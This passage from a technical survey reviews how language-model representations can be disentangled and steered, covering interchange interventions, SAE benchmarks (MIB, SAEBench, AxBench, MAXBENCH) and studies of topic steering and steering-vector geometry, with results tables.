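Separating country from language may not be correct. If the model infers the language spoken in Paris from its country, changing the country from France to Japan should also change the language from French to Japanese. This would lower the Iso score even though the inference is sensible. But the dependence would run mainly one way, since changing the language to Japanese needn't move Paris to Japan. Huang and colleagues found that DAS features for either attribute also affected the other, so a one-way inference doesn't fully explain the result.

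Attributes that are related in the world can sometimes be separated in the model. A city's country determines its continent, yet multi-task DAS separated continent from the other attributes fairly well. Latitude and longitude are among the least correlated city attributes in the benchmark, so their entanglement probably has more to do with how the model represents them than with how they are related in the world. Both are numbers in the same format, and the model may store them in a shared way.

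Changing a text's topic from sport to cooking might also make it more cheerful. A better choice of directions can help separate topic from tone if the model merely stores the two together, but not if it has learned that recipes tend to be cheerful.

### MIB, SAEBench and AxBench

Three benchmarks from 2025 extended the comparison to newer models and SAEs. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used interchange interventions to find variables in a model's reasoning. For multiple-choice science questions, they looked for the position of the correct answer and the letter attached to it.

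A pair of questions can show whether an intervention copies the correct answer's position or its letter. Suppose the base question labels its choices A to D and the fourth is correct, while the source question labels them P to S and the second is correct. Copying only the position should make the model answer B, and copying only the letter should make it answer Q. An intervention that does nothing leaves the answer at D, so it fails both tests on such pairs.

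The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes for Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Every method except DAS learned a mask to choose its dimensions.

| | Position | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 88 (94) |
| Original dimensions | 63 (80) | 82 (99) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 78 (98) |
| SAE latents | 54 (70) | 70 (89) |

DAS did best on average, and SAE latents did no better than the original dimensions. (*MIB* calls the original dimensions "neurons", though they include dimensions of the residual stream.) In the best layer for the letter, the original dimensions beat DAS. Later in the year, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported substantial improvements from methods that transform the vectors non-linearly. These methods may locate a variable more accurately, but they are less like having a single number that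 a person can turn up or down.

*SAEBench* (2025) gathers several tests for SAEs, including a version of RAVEL. Another, targeted probe perturbation, removes latents and compares how much this damages probes for different classes, such as professions (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). This test doesn't check the model's output, and neither does the benchmark that Liu and Han used for their ICA components.

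SAEs now do better on RAVEL than they did in 2024. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a Cause score of 0.698 and an Isolation score of 0.736 for one SAE configuration on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over five training runs. The combined score of 0.717 is well above the 0.5 that doing nothing would score. Both the model and the SAEs differ from those tested in 2024, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from better SAEs.

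*AxBench* (2025) tests steering in open-ended writing, and found that even simple baselines steered better than SAE latents. Steering also fell somewhat short of prompting. According to *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), AxBench has a language model rate each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency, and for how well it follows the original instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. This score would not show whether steering had also changed other meanings, for example by making a text about sport more cheerful.

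The SAEs' poor showing is partly due to how people choose the latents, as Arad and colleagues' results suggest. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a partial rebuttal, used labelled data to select and name the latents. They then came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights.

### Concepts with many values

AxBench treats each concept as present or absent. Appapogu and colleagues tested concepts with many values, namely animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. Topic is more like these concepts, since a sport dimension should cover football, tennis and cricket.

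For each value, they generated 100 sentences that end with it, such as one about the Great Pyramid of Giza that ends with "Egypt". They recorded the model's vectors just before the last word and used ten methods to find the region where a concept's vectors lie. Some methods gave a single direction. Others gave an affine subspace, which consists of the points

s = b + Lq

where b is the average vector for the concept, the columns of L are up to 16 directions, and q says how far to move along each.

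To steer, they drew random points s from the region and moved the model's vector h part of the way towards each one:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

They did this while the model answered ordinary instructions, and added a fourth rating to AxBench's three. The diversity rating is high if the outputs cover many animals, for example, and many kinds of animal. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all four ratings, so its maximum is 2. These are some of the results for Gemma-3-1B:

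| | Concept | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Selected SAE latents | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| One direction (difference in means) | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Random points around the average | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Affine subspace (differences in means) | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.59 |

Affine subspaces clearly beat single directions, but not mainly because they have more directions. Scores changed little between 1 and 16 directions, but fell when the researchers removed the average b. Random points around the average, with no learned directions, did better than one direction. In this model, the location of a concept's vectors seems to matter at least as much as the directions in which they vary. The directions matter too in the three larger models, where random points did much worse.

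The comparison is somewhat unfair to single directions. They have no average b, so the steering formula shrinks the original vector as it adds the direction, by half when α = 0.5. Appapogu and colleagues used the formula anyway because simply adding a direction often made the model mention the same few animals or countries.

Prompting generally beat steering on the larger models but did badly on the smallest. On days of the week, Gemma-3-27B scored 1.87 with prompting, 1.33 with steering along one direction, and between 1.76 and 1.84 with affine subspaces. The best method, which scored 1.93, fitted a closed curve through the seven days, which works because days, unlike topics, have an order.

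These scores are higher when a model covers the whole concept. They don't measure whether one could choose a value within it, for example by changing the output from football to tennis. Only the instruction-following rating checks the rest of the meaning, and it tended to fall as the concept became stronger.

### Steering the topic of news summaries

The most direct test of topic steering and its side effects is in *Beyond Multiple Choice* by Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025). They steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised texts. To test topic steering, they used NEWTS, a collection of news articles that each have two reference summaries focused on different topics. Steering a summary is harder than steering open-ended writing because the summary has to stay true to the article.

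They computed each steering vector as a difference in means, from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property, and added it with a strength λ. A score based on the topic model LDA measured how strongly each summary focused on the chosen topic. For Llama 1B, the averages were:

| | Topic score |
|---|---|
| Steering away, λ = −2 | 0.02 |
| Steering away, λ = −1 | 0.10 |
| Prompt discouraging the topic | 0.13 |
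| Neutral prompt | 0.14 |
| Prompt encouraging the topic | 0.16 |
| Steering towards, λ = 1 | 0.16 |
| Steering towards, λ = 2 | 0.25 |

At a strength of 1, steering matched the encouraging prompt, and at 2 it had a much larger effect. In larger models, steering and prompting controlled the text about equally well. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, and combining it with moderate steering gave the best trade-off between control and quality.

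Above a steering strength of 2, text quality fell substantially. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, then repeated words associated with it. At a strength of 5, the text was so poor that the topic score fell too. Because the score depends on topical vocabulary, some of the gain at high strengths may come from repeated keywords.

Braun and colleagues also checked whether steering one property (topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability) changed the others. It generally didn't, except that steering towards toxicity made summaries more negative. Steering sentiment barely affected toxicity. One would expect this difference, since toxic text is usually negative but most negative text isn't toxic.

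This is good evidence that a direction can change topic without much effect on tone. However, the tests cover few other properties and leave out tense and formality. Invented facts also count as a side effect, even if sentiment and readability stay the same.

### Splitting a topic direction into parts

A difference in means can combine several narrower themes. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. They used texts from PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical research questions, and ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. The usual difference in means between the two gives a single "biomedical" direction.

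They instead paired each biomedical token's vector with the most similar vector from the ordinary texts and subtracted the second from the first. This should cancel much of what the two tokens share and leave the difference in context. They then trained an SAE with only 16 latents on these differences, much as Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoders learn from differences between texts.

Language models described the effect of each dictionary vector and kept the vectors that were relevant, accurately described and distinct. Four vectors remained for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B. They made the model produce text about cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and diseases.

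To test consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the answers to 128 unrelated instructions. A language model named the most prominent new concept in each answer, and the researchers measured how similar these names were. In the layer above, average cosine similarity was 0.205 for the single biomedical direction and 0.329 for the four new ones. In a layer of Llama3.1-8B, it was 0.176 for the single direction and 0.455 for two new ones. In both tested layers of both models, even the least consistent new direction scored higher than the single one.

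Part of the improvement came from the filtering. Randomly chosen differences between token vectors, put through the same filter, also beat the single direction, though in most settings by less than the SAE's vectors did.

Consistency is also a questionable measure for a broad topic, because a biomedical direction that leads to cell signalling in one answer and diabetes in another may be working as intended. The narrower directions suit someone who wants text about treatment in particular, but suppressing biomedicine altogether would require finding all of them, as with the split latents of larger SAEs. Hiramatsu and colleagues say they use "disentanglement" in a loose sense. They showed that steering with different vectors has distinguishable effects, but didn't test whether it leaves tone or tense unchanged.

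### Why one direction steers some texts and not others

Averages over many texts hide large differences between individual cases. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation for these differences in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They subtract a text's vector from the vector of a version that expresses the target concept. The result, which they call the text's axis, is the best direction for steering that text. A steering vector computed from other texts usually deviates from this axis.

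The deviation is at right angles to the axis, and Gao and colleagues approximate it with a plane. The axis and plane together suggest a cylinder. Because concepts overlap, some directions in the plane strengthen the target concept and others strengthen its competitors. They call the regions with these different effects sensitive and non-sensitive sectors. Two steering vectors can be equally close to the axis, yet one can work and the other fail because they deviate into different sectors.

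One can predict roughly how much the deviation matters from its size, but not which sector it falls in. The reason is superposition. In the earlier example, sport, cooking and politics had the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) in two dimensions. A change of 1 in sport alone gives the vector (1, 0). A change of 2 in sport and 1 in each of the other topics gives

2(1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) + (−0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0)

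The two changes mix topics differently but produce the same vector, so we can't recover the mixture from the vector. By this argument, we also can't tell how the competing concepts will respond to a deviation.

Gao and colleagues tested their hypothesis with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B. As they removed more of the deviation, outputs stayed coherent at higher steering strengths, but they also had to steer more strongly to make the concept appear. These results agree with the hypothesis, but computing a text's axis requires a version of the text that already expresses the concept, which an ordinary user of steering wouldn't have.

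The next test compared pairs of texts with similar axes. If the axis determined the sectors, the concept should appear at similar steering strengths in both texts. In one layer of Gemma, the correlation between the similarity of the axes and the difference in the required strengths was only −0.034. This result fits the hypothesis, but any other cause of variation that the axis doesn't capture would produce it too. One such cause could be Shafran and Geva's responsiveness, since the same push has less effect where words for the concept are very unlikely to begin with. The model's output probabilities may therefore predict the effects of steering better than its geometry alone.

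In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about single directions. They argue that a useful direction often exists but takes many trials to find, because the best layer and strength differ between concepts. Benchmarks that fix the layer, as *MAXBENCH* does for each model, may therefore understate how well single directions work.

The researchers studied 20 concepts in three models. Some concepts, such as cooking, cryptography and economics, are close to topics, but the aim was to bring them into answers on any subject. For each layer, the researchers measured how consistently the differences between texts with and without the concept pointed in the same direction. When they searched only the 15 layers with the most agreement, they needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to get within 5% of the best result, and the best result hardly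 changed.

Some concepts remained difficult to steer. To explain this, Robertson and colleagues define granularity as the average similarity of the differences within one question divided by the average over all pairs. If the similarity is 0.6 within questions and 0.3 overall, granularity is 2, and the concept's direction changes considerably from one question to the next. Granularity correlated at −0.46 with the best steering result and at 0.44 with the number of trials.

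These correlations leave most of the variation unexplained. But researchers can calculate granularity before steering anything, so it is an easy first check on whether a topic has one direction that works across texts. If the direction for sport differs between business news and recipes, no single dimension can match both.
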